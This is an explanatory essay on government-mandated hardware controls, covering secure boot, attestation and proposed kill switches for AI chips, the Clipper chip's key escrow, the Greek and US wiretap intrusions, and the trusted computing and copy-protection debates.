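# Government-mandated control of computer hardware: secure enclaves, remote shutdown and the risk of centralised power

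## How a chip can be made to obey someone other than its owner

A hardware mandate is a legal requirement that certain devices contain a mechanism to monitor, limit or disable them. Governments have pursued the idea since at least 1993, when the United States promoted an encryption chip whose keys the government could obtain. The latest American bills, from 2025 and 2026, cover the chips used to train and run artificial intelligence and the companies that operate those chips. Supporters hope to catch smugglers, deter thieves or stop a dangerous AI system. Critics reply that the same mechanism works just as well for a government that wants to silence its opponents, or for an intruder who steals the key.

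The underlying technology is already in common use. A recent iPhone starts only with an operating system that Apple has approved. No law required this, and most owners are probably better off for it, but the phone contains nearly every component that a government mandate would need.

### Keys and signatures inside a phone

Control of this kind relies on digital signatures. A signer has two matched numbers: a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. The signer uses the private key to make a signature for a file, and anyone with the public key can check it. Nobody can feasibly produce a signature that passes the check without the private key. So if a device contains a public key and runs only files with a matching signature, it runs only what has been approved by whoever holds the private key, referred to here as the key-holder.

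Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* describes how these devices check at start-up that their software comes from Apple. The main processor first runs a small program in read-only memory, the Boot ROM. The factory builds this code and Apple's public key into the chip, and no later software can alter them. The Boot ROM runs the next program, a loader named iBoot, only if it carries Apple's signature. iBoot then checks the core of the operating system in the same way. If a check fails, the device enters a recovery mode, and the owner has to connect it to a computer and restore the factory settings. Engineers call this sequence secure boot. They call the Boot ROM and the key the root of trust, because all later security checks depend on them and nothing checks them.

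Firmware is the low-level software that operates a device's hardware. It is called signed firmware when the device accepts it only with an approved signature. Apple requires a separate approval for each phone. Apple's *Secure software updates* explains that a phone about to install an update sends Apple's server a random number, the chip's identifier and a hash of each part of the new software. A hash is a short number computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the number. The server checks the hashes against its list of permitted versions, adds the chip's identifier and signs the result, so the approval works only for that phone. To keep people from going back to an old version with known security holes, Apple stops signing it. This is sensible security practice, but it also gives Apple a veto over what is installed on a device that somebody else owns.

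A secure enclave is a part of a processor that keeps its keys and code out of reach of the rest of the machine and, in some designs, the machine's owner. The iPhone's version, described in Apple's *The Secure Enclave*, is a small separate processor on the main chip, with its own Boot ROM, its own operating system and an encrypted region of memory. During manufacture, the enclave generates a random key and writes it into fuses in the silicon. Software can have the enclave encrypt or decrypt data with that key but cannot read the key itself, and Apple keeps no copy. The enclave combines the key with the owner's passcode to unlock the owner's data. After ten wrong guesses at an iPhone's passcode, a companion chip permanently erases the data.

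Control of an iPhone is therefore split between Apple, which decides which operating system may run, and the person with the passcode, who decides who sees the photographs. The hardware doesn't require this division. If the factory had kept a copy of each fused key for a government ministry, the same circuits could leave the owner with much less control over who sees the photographs.

All of this depends on the chip's tamper resistance, meaning how hard it is for someone with physical possession of a device to alter it or extract its keys. One well-known attack pushes the voltage or clock speed out of range so that the chip malfunctions and skips a check. Apple's enclave has monitoring circuits that stop its clocks when that happens. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), a reference document from the body that standardises internet protocols,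 describes a wide range of protection, from a Bluetooth speaker, where the only real barrier may be a sturdy case, to hardware built to survive someone opening the chip package. Security engineering usually protects an owner from outsiders, but the document notes that in many cases the owner must also be unable to modify or extract the keys, because otherwise the owner could forge the device's statements.

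### One attestation exchange

Those "statements" are the last piece. Remote attestation is a signed statement by a chip, checkable from a distance, of what it is and what software it runs. Suppose an employer wants to know that the phone opening the company's mail is a genuine iPhone with a current operating system. In outline, and following Apple's *Attestation process security*, the exchange goes like this:

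1. The employer's server, the verifier, sends the phone a fresh random number. An old recording of an earlier answer will not contain it.
2. The phone supplies measurements of its software. It took these while starting up, by computing a fingerprint of each main component and storing the results in hardware registers.
3. The enclave puts the fingerprints, the phone's identifiers and the random number into one record and signs it with a private key tied to that phone.
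4. Apple's servers check the signature, look up the phone's manufacturing record and compare the fingerprints with those of official releases. Then they issue a certificate listing only what they could confirm. If they cannot recognise the phone as genuine Apple hardware, they issue nothing.
5. The employer's server checks that the certificate comes from Apple and contains the random number from step 1, and reads off the operating system version.

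On AMD's server processors, the verifier does more of this work itself. It downloads AMD's certificate for that individual chip, traces it back to AMD's root key, uses it to check the signature on the chip's report, and then compares the reported fingerprint with the one it expected (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, *AMD SEV-SNP*, 2026). The verifier must know the right fingerprint in advance, so somebody has to be able to rebuild the software byte for byte. Even a stray timestamp in a file is enough to change the fingerprint.

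A report that passes verification proves that it came from real AMD hardware, with a particular firmware version, that started from a particular set of bytes. It does not prove that the software is safe, because the chip will attest to software containing a backdoor just as it would to any other. The report also does not show that nobody has broken in since the machine started. Birkholz and colleagues note that a device's state can change immediately after it produces the evidence.

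The proof also depends entirely on the manufacturer. Asad and colleagues say this replaces trust in many parties with "concentrated trust in one", and they report a case where that trust failed. Using software alone, researchers extracted the secret from which AMD's first generation of these chips derived their signing keys, and could then forge reports. AMD's design also assumes that whoever houses the machine will not physically attack the chip. That assumption may be acceptable to a cloud customer, but not to a government trying to restrain the machine's owner. How well the enclaves in AI chips would resist their owners is disputed.

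Mandates are also limited by the owner's ability to switch the chip off. AMD's design does not guarantee that the protected software will keep running, because no chip can enforce that against someone who controls its power. The owner can also stop reports by cutting the power or blocking the message, and although the verifier can refuse to accept a missing report, it has no way to make one arrive.

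### Reporting, limiting, disabling

A mandate can create three powers over a device: to make it report, to limit what it does, and to disable it. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives an example of each for AI chips.

A chip could report roughly where it is by answering a signal from a server in a known place, because the delay puts an upper bound on how far away the chip can be. That could show that a chip is not in China without giving its exact position or revealing what it is computing. The exporter could limit chips by capping the number that can exchange data at high speed, so that a buyer can use them for ordinary work but cannot join thousands of them to train a leading AI model. To make chips that can be disabled, the maker could design each one to need a licence that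 runs down as the chip calculates. When the licence runs out, the chip slows down or turns off.

Reporting looks like the mildest form of control, though how mild it is depends on what the report contains. Birkholz and colleagues warn that attestation evidence can reveal a lot about a device and potentially about the people who use it. The designer has some choice over what the evidence includes. For example, Apple leaves the serial number out of a phone's attestation under one form of enrolment to protect the user's privacy.

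Limiting a chip differs from disabling it mostly in how much collateral damage it causes. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues for limiting, on the grounds that a full-chip kill switch is too drastic for many threats because it also stops unrelated work on the same system.

A rule that requires chips to report can also give someone the power to disable them. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could keep the ability to restrain advanced AI, proposes that new AI chips should have to attest their location "in order to function". A chip that cannot get its report accepted would stop working, so whoever runs the server that accepts reports could stop any of these chips by rejecting its report. Disabling the chip is a natural choice because a reporting rule needs some penalty for failing to report. Inspections or fines would also serve, but they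 are slower and hard to impose on a smuggler in another country.

### Hardware, firmware and hidden switches

Putting a control in the chip makes it harder to remove than putting it in software. An owner who can install a different operating system can get rid of a rule in ordinary software in an afternoon, whereas removing one from silicon takes a physical attack or a flaw in the design. Firmware falls in between, and secure boot gives it some of the hardware's protection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) raises the possibility of adding operating licences to AI chips already in use through a firmware update, but rates the result as very unlikely to be secure against a state. Security cameras around the machines might partly make up for this weakness, if the owner lets inspectors in. The permanence of hardware also means that nobody can correct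 a mistake in a Boot ROM after the chip has left the factory.

An openly required mechanism also differs from a backdoor that the designer hides from the buyer. The circuit may be identical, but outsiders can test the open mechanism, argue about it in a legislature or decline to buy it. In August 2025 NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, denied that its chips had backdoors after a Chinese regulator summoned the company over the allegation (MLex, *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors*, 2025). In the same statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, NVIDIA attacked proposals for mandated switches that could disable its processors "without user knowledge and consent". Under a public mandate, users are told that a switch exists, though perhaps not when someone uses it, but they are not asked for their consent.

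Software can be copied for free, but advanced chips can only be made in a few extremely expensive plants. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual case for regulating computing power: large training runs need buildings and electricity that others can detect, sellers can withhold the chips, and regulators can count the calculations. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that if a few cooperating states contain all production of the latest AI chips, they can require security features in every one. A rule that binds a few plants then affects buyers all over the world, including those in countries whose legislatures never voted on it.

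That leverage is temporary. Ansari cites an estimate that the more ambitious mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, and judges that manufacture may not stay this concentrated for longer than that. Chips sold in the meantime would lack the new hardware.

### What to ask of any mandate

The key may be held by the owner, the maker, a government or several parties together. Makers and users of personal computers argued over who should hold it in the early 2000s. A government that can order a manufacturer to sign, or to stop signing, has most of the power without holding the key itself.

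A device can be designed to fail closed, meaning it stops when no permission arrives, or to fail open, meaning it runs until it is told to stop. An iPhone does some of each. It can start its installed system without fresh permission from Apple, but it cannot install an update without contacting Apple's servers. Both designs have drawbacks for a mandate. An owner can defeat a fail-open switch by blocking the shutdown message. Blocking messages does not defeat a fail-closed switch, but every device then depends on the key-holder continuing to exist and running its servers competently.

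The second problem appeared in March 2025, when Google's second-generation Chromecasts, small devices that play video from a phone on a television, stopped accepting video although nobody had decided to switch them off. Phones displayed a warning that the device was "untrusted". Cluley (2025), in *Chromecast chaos*, linked the failure to a certificate, and users on Google's support forum worked out that a ten-year certificate had expired. Google (2025) began sending out a fix on 13 March and announced on 17 March that the disruption was over, except for people who had tried a factory reset. Some of them had to wait until 20 March for a new version of the app.

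A mandate that covers a few hundred data centres differs greatly from one that covers every phone, but loose drafting can make the first resemble the second. According to NVIDIA, the family of processors that includes those used to train AI models is also used in medical scanners, air-traffic radar, self-driving cars and game consoles.

In the iPhone exchange above, Apple's servers either issue a certificate or do not, and the protocol gives the owner no way to object. For an employee locked out of company mail, this is a nuisance that the IT department can fix. When a state holds the key and the device is someone's only phone, or a hospital's computers, reviewing the decision requires a court or some other body that can order the machine back on. Such a review helps only if the owner can find out who turned the machine off and can manage without it until the ruling.

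## The Clipper chip, 1993 to 1996: encryption with keys held by the government

In 1992 AT&T announced the TSD-3600, a box that fitted between a telephone's handset and its base and encrypted calls to anyone who had the same box. Officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. Matt Blaze, then a cryptographer at AT&T, recalls in *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)* that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, hurriedly designed replacement encryption that the authorities could decrypt. AT&T agreed to use it in return for a large government order. According to a government briefing from February 1993, published by the privacy group EPIC, the plan was to buy 9,000 boxes at about $1,000 each.

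The White House announced the Clipper chip on 16 April 1993. It relied on key escrow, which means storing copies of encryption keys with a third party so that the authorities can decrypt messages.

### How the chip and the escrow worked

At the start of a call, the two phones agreed on a session key, a secret number used only for that conversation. The chip used it to encrypt the sound with Skipjack, a cipher designed by the NSA. Skipjack's key was 80 bits long, compared with 56 for the government's existing standard. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so an eavesdropper would have had about 17 million times as many to try.

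Each chip also carried a serial number, its own unit key, and a family key shared by all the chips. The chip encrypted the session key with the unit key, added its serial number, encrypted the two together with the family key, and sent the result along with the call. The designers called this packet the law enforcement access field. The receiving phone could not extract the session key from the packet, whose only purpose was to let the authorities decrypt the call.

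To do that they needed the unit key, and no single agency had a copy. Denning and Smid (1994), in *Key Escrowing Today*, describe how the government divided it. In a secure room, with officers from two escrow agencies present, a computer generated the unit key and a random number of the same length. It compared them bit by bit, writing 1 where they differed and 0 where they matched. If the key began 1011 and the random number 0110, the result began 1101. One agency took the random number and the other took the result. Comparing those two numbers in the same way recovers the key, but either one alone gives a thief no information about it. Cutting the key in half would have been much less secure, because a thief with 40 of the 80 bits could have found the rest by trying every combination.

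The two agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and an office of the Treasury. They kept their components, in encrypted form, on floppy disks in safes that took two people to open. Police who came across a Clipper call on a wiretap would have proceeded as follows:

1. They already had a court order for the tap, and the phone company was relaying the line to a monitoring site.
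2. A computer there, the decrypt processor, used the family key to open the access field and read the chip's serial number.
3. The police sent both escrow agencies the serial number and a certification that the wiretap was lawful. A government attorney had to confirm it.
4. Officers from both agencies carried their disks to the monitoring site and loaded them into the processor, which rebuilt the unit key.
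5. The processor used the unit key to recover the session key of each call. Both phones used the same session key, so one phone's unit key opened both sides of the conversation.
6. When the authorised period ended, the police had to erase the unit key and send the agencies confirmation.

When Denning and Smid wrote, the agencies had not yet released a key for a real case.

The last step was the weakest, because a unit key lasted as long as its chip and so still worked after the warrant expired. One industry group pointed out that whoever obtained the key could decrypt everything the phone had ever sent or would send. NIST replied in *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994), leaving the matter to administrative procedures and acknowledging that the first chips contained no technical control.

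Split custody protected well against a burglar or a corrupt official at one agency, but much less against a dishonest administration. Commerce, the Treasury and the FBI all belong to the executive branch, and the rules required the escrow agencies to release their key components once they received a proper certification, without reviewing whether the wiretap was justified. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a review by a committee of outside experts, lists courts, manufacturers and customers among the other possible escrow agents, and recent proposals for AI chips would divide the key among several bodies. Clipper's users had no part in the release of their keys, and the law generally required that they be told of a wiretap only afterwards.

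### Promoting a voluntary standard

The government never mandated Clipper. NIST described its use as "totally voluntary", even for federal agencies, and the National Research Council cites a legal opinion that forcing it on private buyers would have required a new law. The government relied instead on its buying power and its control of export licensing.

The White House's *Public Encryption Management* (1993) summarises a directive in which the president told the Attorney General to use money from forfeited assets to buy devices containing the chip, and to ask manufacturers to install it. Ten months later, the White House's *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994) announced procedures for exporting Clipper products to most countries, but kept export limits on "the most sophisticated encryption devices". A manufacturer that wanted to sell one strong product at home and abroad therefore had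 a commercial reason to choose Clipper. Under the standard, a phone also needed escrow to make secure calls to a Clipper phone. The National Research Council notes that this was a design choice and that a different specification could have let phones with and without escrow work together.

Many people suspected that the government would later make Clipper compulsory. In April 1993 officials had declined to rule out legal limits on stronger encryption, calling this "a fundamental policy question" for a coming review. Two hundred individuals wrote to NIST asking for guarantees that Clipper was not a first step towards banning other encryption. By February 1994 the White House was saying that it did not intend to mandate a particular technology or restrict encryption within the country.

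### The case for Clipper

Denning had reviewed the secret design as an outside expert and Smid managed the escrow programme, so their article is a defence by insiders. They argue that court-authorised wiretaps had been essential against organised crime, drug trafficking, corruption and terrorism, and that encryption would make the wiretaps useless. According to the National Research Council, Clinton administration officials said they had seen three choices: do nothing and lose the wiretaps, promote weak encryption and leave businesses exposed, or promote strong encryption with escrow.

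Most telephone calls in 1993 had no encryption, and an eavesdropper could listen with a pair of clips in the basement of an apartment building. Someone who switched from an ordinary phone to a Clipper phone gained privacy against everyone except the authorities. The National Research Council accepts this, but adds that strong encryption without escrow would have given the same person more privacy.

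The loss of wiretaps to encryption was mostly a forecast. NIST acknowledged that police had so far met "very little encryption", because it was expensive and awkward to use. Cheap encryption did spread, as forecast, but it was much less clear that Clipper would help, because a criminal could buy something else. When commenters raised this, NIST replied only that the administration had chosen to encourage widespread use. According to the National Research Council, officials hoped that good escrowed products would shrink the market for unescrowed ones. Clipper could therefore catch careful criminals only if almost everyone used it, which depended on people preferring it to other products.

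### Secrecy, stored keys and foreign buyers

Fifteen industry organisations and 193 individuals objected that the public could not examine Skipjack because it was secret. One reason for the secrecy was that anyone who knew the algorithm could have used it in products without escrow. The government let five outside experts study Skipjack. They found no significant risk of a hidden trapdoor, though the National Research Council notes that they had limited time and resources.

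The secret was built into every phone, so keeping it also depended on nobody opening a chip and reading its contents. NIST estimated that the current version would hold out for only one to four years against a specialised laboratory spending $1 million to $4 million.

Critics also objected to the store of keys. The National Research Council wrote that escrow "by design introduces a system weakness", because users are exposed if the procedures protecting the keys fail. Denning and Smid describe many safeguards, including numbered tamper-detecting packages and audit logs under two-person control. These look adequate for a few thousand phones. But couriers with floppy disks are slow, and the planned final system would have kept the key components on workstations and sent them to the police electronically, so that decryption could begin within two hours of a valid request. The keys would still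 have been encrypted, but an intruder would no longer have needed physical access to a safe to reach them.

Foreign buyers had the most obvious reason to avoid Clipper, because the United States would hold the keys. In a May 1994 hearing statement archived by Elon University, Senator Patrick Leahy questioned Clipper's value across borders if foreign governments and networks would not use it. The National Research Council thought foreign governments were "highly unlikely" to buy it for secure communications.

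### Why it failed

Time (1994) reported a poll of 1,000 Americans in which two-thirds considered the privacy of phone calls more important than preserving police wiretaps, and 80 per cent opposed Clipper when told about it. Nearly all the industry and individual comments sent to NIST also opposed Clipper. These are weaker evidence of public opinion, because a campaign group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, had collected and forwarded 225 of the 298. In 1994 Blaze showed that users could circumvent the escrow, though Denning and Smid judged his attack impractical for live phone calls.

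The Clipper chip sold poorly. According to the National Research Council, AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 of its encrypting telephone devices by early 1996, including some models without the chip. If the government bought the 9,000 it had planned, it accounted for most of those sales. Blaze writes that no other company built a commercial product on the system, and that the government was the only major customer and left most of its units unopened in storage for over ten years.

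Price was part of the problem, but Clipper's distinctive feature, key escrow, also did nothing for the buyer. A company that keeps spare copies of its own keys can recover files when an employee leaves or forgets a password, but Clipper's users had no access to their escrowed keys, which were held for the government's use. The phone attachment cost over $1,000, while free encryption software without escrow was already circulating on the internet.

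By 1996 the chip no longer mattered commercially. The same escrow design had better prospects inside the Defense Department, where the NSA had invited bids for 750,000 encryption cards that used it. The department could require its staff to use the cards, but the government could not require telephone customers to use the chip. The administration meanwhile turned to software, offering to relax export limits for products with "properly escrowed" keys. NIST did not withdraw the *Escrowed Encryption Standard* until October 2015.

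### What happened when governments did get access

Clipper was never used widely enough to show whether outsiders would have obtained the keys. Telephone networks provide better evidence. In 1994, Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which requires American carriers to build networks that allow court-ordered wiretaps. Manufacturers of telephone equipment put similar functions into the switches they sold abroad.

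In Greece, somebody used those functions to tap about 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's network between August 2004 and March 2005. The targets included the prime minister, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) reconstructs the case from parliamentary depositions and technical documents.

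Ericsson, the Swedish company that made Vodafone's switches, supplied wiretapping in two parts. One part copied a call to a police line. The other, an optional management program, recorded each authorised request, so that an auditor could compare this record with the list of active taps and find any tap without a warrant. Vodafone received the copying function in an upgrade in early 2003 but had not bought the management program. The intruders added about 6,500 lines of software, which operated the copying function directly, sent the calls to other mobile phones and hid itself from technicians. An audit might still have missed the taps, because the intruders kept their list of targets in a hidden part of the switch's memory.

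The taps were discovered by accident, after the intruders updated their software in January 2005 and text messages stopped getting through. Five investigations followed. Investigators worked out how the taps operated and recovered the list of numbers, but by 2007 they had not established who was responsible, or whether the case was connected to the death of a Vodafone network planner, who was found hanged the day before the company informed the government. Vodafone had made the investigators' work harder by removing the rogue software before the police could trace the receiving phones, and later by losing access logs in an upgrade and destroying visitors' books. A Greek regulator fined the company €76 million.

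Blaze (2007) wrote in *Debugging the Greek cellphone scandal* that the affair confirmed what he and others had warned about for years, that wiretap interfaces built into networks become "inviting targets for abuse". However, the Greek decree setting out procedures for lawful interception took effect only on 10 March 2005, the day the government learned of the taps. The copying function had arrived two years earlier with a routine upgrade, so the affair was not quite a case of a mandate backfiring.

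The American case directly involves a legal mandate. On 13 November 2024 the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA (2024) announced that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several telephone companies. The hackers had stolen call records, compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information that American law enforcement had requested under court orders. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile were among the companies affected, and that some of the stolen information came from the systems used for court-ordered surveillance.

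Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) explains that those systems also handle orders to watch suspected agents of foreign governments. A foreign intelligence service that could read such orders might learn which of its agents the United States had identified. It is not publicly known whether that happened. An official would not tell Nextgov which intelligence-surveillance systems the hackers had reached, and the FBI and CISA did not state that the hackers had used the wiretap equipment itself to listen to calls. Officials also said the campaign began with much broader aims, so the wiretap systems may have been a valuable find rather than the original target. Federal officials later recommended that Americans use encrypted communications, whose spread had worried their predecessors in 1993.

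### Bad security, or a bad idea?

A defender of mandated access can reply that both networks were badly protected. Spinellis, in *A Phone Exchange Rootkit*, found logging and process "severly lacking" at Vodafone, where the switches kept transaction logs for only five days. According to Defense-Aerospace's *FBI Reveals Salt Typhoon’s Multi-Year Campaign That Breached Telecom Carriers*, the hackers in the American case used old flaws in network equipment and stolen passwords to get in. Intruders with that much control could have taken call records even from a carrier with no wiretap system.

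This point is fair about the call records but weaker on the rest. The Greek intruders would have had to write the call-copying function themselves if Ericsson had not supplied it, and the American carriers would have had no surveillance requests for intruders to copy if they had not been carrying out surveillance. Lawmakers should also expect poor security, because a law like CALEA applies to careless carriers as well as careful ones, and some telephone switches run continuously for decades. The two cases are good evidence that capable intruders will use official access when they find it. They cannot show how often this happens, since nobody hears about undetected intrusions or systems that keep intruders out.

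NVIDIA cited Clipper as a warning in 2025, when it argued against mandated switches in its own chips, but the comparison with these break-ins is loose. Both sets of intruders got into running computers that could already tap calls or hold the results, so they didn't need to steal a cryptographic key. A chip that obeys only signed commands is harder to misuse in this way, if the key-holder keeps the signing key offline and the chip's firmware has no exploitable flaw. Clipper's planned move from couriers to electronic delivery suggests that there will be pressure to bring the signing key online whenever the authorities want quick results.

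Whether misuse is noticed also depends on the kind of control. The Greek taps lasted for months because a copied phone call sounds normal to the people talking. Misuse of a location-reporting system could go unnoticed in the same way. The owner of a disabled data centre would know within minutes, but the damage would already be done.

Vodafone's technicians isolated the rogue software on 7 March 2005, and the chief executive ordered its removal the next day. Recovery could be harder with chips. If someone stole the key used to control millions of chips, and the designers had provided no way to replace it, the owners would have to buy new chips or keep running hardware that the thief could control.

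## Trusted computing and the bill to require copy protection in digital devices

People who disliked the Clipper chip could buy a different telephone, but buyers of personal computers had less choice because most computers ran Microsoft's software on Intel's processors. In October 1999 those two companies joined Compaq, IBM and Hewlett-Packard in founding the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance, which would write a standard for a security chip that any computer maker could install. *Trusted Computing* (Hinde, 2004), a thesis on the controversy that followed, dates the first specification to July 2001.

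Meanwhile, film and music companies, alarmed by file-sharing, wanted Congress to require copy protection in every device that could play their work. Critics suspected that trusted computing and the proposed mandate would merge, with the computer industry supplying the chip and Congress making it compulsory.

### The chip and Palladium

The alliance's chip became known as the Trusted Platform Module, or TPM. It creates keys and keeps them out of reach of the computer's software. It also stores hashes of the programs that run as the computer starts. The TPM only keeps a record, and the computer starts whatever the owner has installed, whereas an iPhone's Boot ROM runs only approved software.

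The owner can use this record to "seal" a file, so that the chip releases the file's key only if the hashes are the same as when the owner sealed it. If a virus has altered the operating system, the hashes differ and the file stays encrypted. The chip can also sign the record for remote attestation.

In July 2002 Microsoft announced Palladium, a plan to build more of this protection into Windows and the PC (Microsoft, 2002). *Trusted Computing*, Schoen's 2003 paper for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), describes two further features. Hardware would hide a protected program's memory from all other software, even the operating system, and would guard the program's keyboard input and screen output against spying. A worm called SirCam had recently emailed people's private documents to strangers, who could not have read them if the owners had sealed the files.

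### Senator Hollings's bill

Senator Fritz Hollings of South Carolina, chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, drafted a copy-protection bill in 2001. On 21 March 2002 he and five other senators introduced a revised version, S. 2048, the *Consumer Broadband and Digital Television Promotion Act* (2002). It would have barred manufacturers, importers and sellers from selling or shipping a digital media device in interstate commerce "unless the device includes and utilizes standard security technologies".

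The bill defined a digital media device as any hardware or software that reproduces copyrighted works in digital form, turns them into pictures or sound, or retrieves them and passes them on. Most text and pictures on a computer are under copyright, so the definition covered PCs, music players and programs such as web browsers.

Device makers, copyright owners and consumer groups would have had a year to agree on a standard. If they failed, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would have written one. Either way, the technology had to carry out the "directions of copyright owners", so private companies would have decided what the government-imposed mechanism enforced.

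The bill barred anyone from using the technology to stop people recording television programmes for lawful use at home, and it required the rules to take account of fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. It also exempted devices already sold. But anyone who knowingly removed or altered the copy protection would have faced the penalties of existing copyright law, some of them criminal.

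That ban was hard to reconcile with another clause, which required any software in the standard to be based on open source code, which anyone may read and change. USENIX's *S. 2048*, a conference slide summarising the bill, listed open source players and general-purpose computers as likely to be illegal.

Hollings had a reasonable argument for a mandate. According to the bill's findings, voluntary agreements had failed because nothing stopped other manufacturers from selling devices without protection. Customers would presumably prefer those devices. Studios were also reluctant to release films for digital television, which the government wanted people to adopt. The official target for ending analogue broadcasts was 31 December 2006, with exceptions for places where too few households were ready (Congressional Research Service, 2005).

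The bill never reached a vote. Senator Patrick Leahy, who chaired the Judiciary Committee and had questioned Clipper in 1994, said he could "not support" it, according to MDWiki's *Consumer Broadband and Digital Television Promotion Act*. The 2002 Congressional Record index, in GovInfo's *Consumer Broadband and Digital Television Promotion Act*, lists nothing about the bill after the day Hollings introduced it. Hollings then lost his chairmanship. Because there was no vote, the reasons the bill failed are partly guesswork, but according to its findings, "competing business interests" had prevented agreement, and many technology companies did not want Congress designing their products.

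Copyright owners got a narrower rule from the FCC. In November 2003 it required digital television receivers made from July 2005 to detect a "broadcast flag", a marker in the signal, and limit the redistribution of flagged programmes. Library and consumer groups sued. On 6 May 2005 a federal appeals court in Washington struck the rule down, holding that Congress had given the FCC power to regulate the transmission of signals but not what a machine does after receiving them. The court did not decide whether the flag was a good idea, and Congress could still have required it by law.

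### When the owner counts as an attacker

A bank can use attestation to avoid sending account details to a computer with a virus, but also to turn away a customer who uses a browser the bank has not approved. The bank learns only whether the software is on its list, so it cannot tell whether the owner or a thief replaced a program.

Before attestation, owners could lie about what software their computers were running. Some banks claimed to require Microsoft's browser, and customers with other browsers set them to impersonate it. Schoen thought this kind of deception was nearly always good for owners, because a company could not force people to change their software if it could not tell what they were using.

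In *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (2003), Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, argued at length against the technology and described how a studio such as Disney could use it. A PC would prove to Disney's server that it was running an approved player. The server would then send an encrypted film, and a chip in the PC would release the key only to that player, which could enforce Disney's terms on how often and where the customer watched.

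Anderson was more worried about documents. A law firm that had received protected files from a thousand clients would need permission from each of them to move the files to a rival word processor, which would let Microsoft raise its prices. A court that found a paper defamatory could order the software company to delete it from every computer. The programmer John Walker took this fear much further in a 2003 essay. Anderson also imagined an American president in 2010 with two red buttons, one that launches missiles at China and another that "turns off all the PCs in China". He admitted this was a slight exaggeration.

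Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, called the technology "treacherous computing". In *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, first published in 2002, he described an employee whose boss emails an order to do something illegal. At the time the employee could forward the email to a reporter, but under the new system the reporter's computer might be unable to open it. Stallman also feared that people would be unable to run free operating systems, because some versions of the scheme would require a company to authorise them first.

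In *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA*, Safford (2002), an IBM researcher speaking for himself, replied to an earlier version of Anderson's paper. He said he had checked his points on a real chip, and that it could not control what a computer ran. The specification contained no list of approved hardware or banned serial numbers, and owners could switch the chip off. Its designers had not tried to make it resist physical attack by its owner, and copy protection would need that resistance. Safford thought copy protection was "stupid", but saw no reason to blame a security chip for it.

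Microsoft made a similar point about Palladium, which it said played no part in starting the operating system and so could not block one (quoted in AARG!Anonymous, 2002, *New Palladium FAQ available*). Schoen's notes of a meeting with Microsoft, *Palladium summary?*, record the company's view that people who create information may set terms for its use, and that anyone who dislikes the terms can decline the information. But copy protection was clearly among the intended uses. Government documents obtained by EPIC describe Palladium's applications for it.

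Safford was right about the chip, and Anderson's revised paper of August 2003 describes it as a "passive monitoring component". Safford's point did not answer the main objection, which was about what distant companies would do with the chip's reports. Anderson wrote that an owner could turn the chip off but might then be unable to open files or use a bank account. EFF (2004) told the makers' group that there were "no limits in principle" to the policies that others could enforce this way.

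The alliance's successor, the Trusted Computing Group, partly accepted this in 2005. In its published principles, the group said it was inappropriate to coerce people into using the chip, and put the reporting mechanism under the owner's control. In *Trusted Computing Best Practices*, on his site Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier praised the document but noted that compliance was voluntary. He suspected Microsoft of delaying the principles so that they would not apply to its next version of Windows, though he inferred this from the timing and had no direct evidence of the motive.

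### Owner override

EFF did not want to abolish the chip. According to Boing Boing's *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy* (2002), people working on trusted computing had asked how to redesign it so that it mainly served owners. Schoen proposed "owner override", which would let the owner make the chip give false information.

Linux Journal's *Give TCPA an Owner Override* describes how an owner who was physically at the machine could tell the chip to sign a report containing hashes of the owner's choice instead of the real ones. A customer with an unapproved browser could again pass as someone with an approved one. A virus could not use the override, because it could not pass the check that the owner was present. An employer that owned its staff's computers would keep the override for itself and could still check what those computers ran.

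The drawback is that a report would no longer prove anything to someone who distrusts the owner. Schoen listed uses this would rule out, such as stopping cheats in online games or sending a calculation to a stranger's computer and relying on the result. A bank would also find it harder to protect customers from their own mistakes, such as approving a change that a fraudster had talked them into. He thought these losses were acceptable because ordinary PCs had never offered such guarantees.

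Freedom to Tinker's *Fixing Trusted Computing* (2003) endorsed EFF's proposal. The blog Unlimited Freedom (2003) called it inconsistent, arguing that if EFF was worried about lock-in, it should also object to sealed files, because sealing can stop a rival program from reading them. That seems right about documents, although Schoen had acknowledged that sealing could make lock-in worse.

The standard never included owner override. The proposal still looks like a good trade-off for PCs, but it would defeat almost any hardware mandate. A government that wants to verify what an AI company's chips are doing needs reports that the company can't fake, and owner override would let the company fake them.

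### Can a computer run everything except one program?

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and former EFF employee, made a broader argument against the Hollings bill and its successors. In *The Coming War on General Computation* (Doctorow, 2011), he observes that legislators can ban hands-free phones from cars and still have cars. They would not try to stop bank robberies by regulating wheels, since nobody can make a wheel that works for everyone except robbers. Spreadsheets, games and programs that copy films all use the same basic operations, so a manufacturer cannot remove only the part that copies films. Legislators nevertheless treat programs like the car phone, as features that a manufacturer can leave out.

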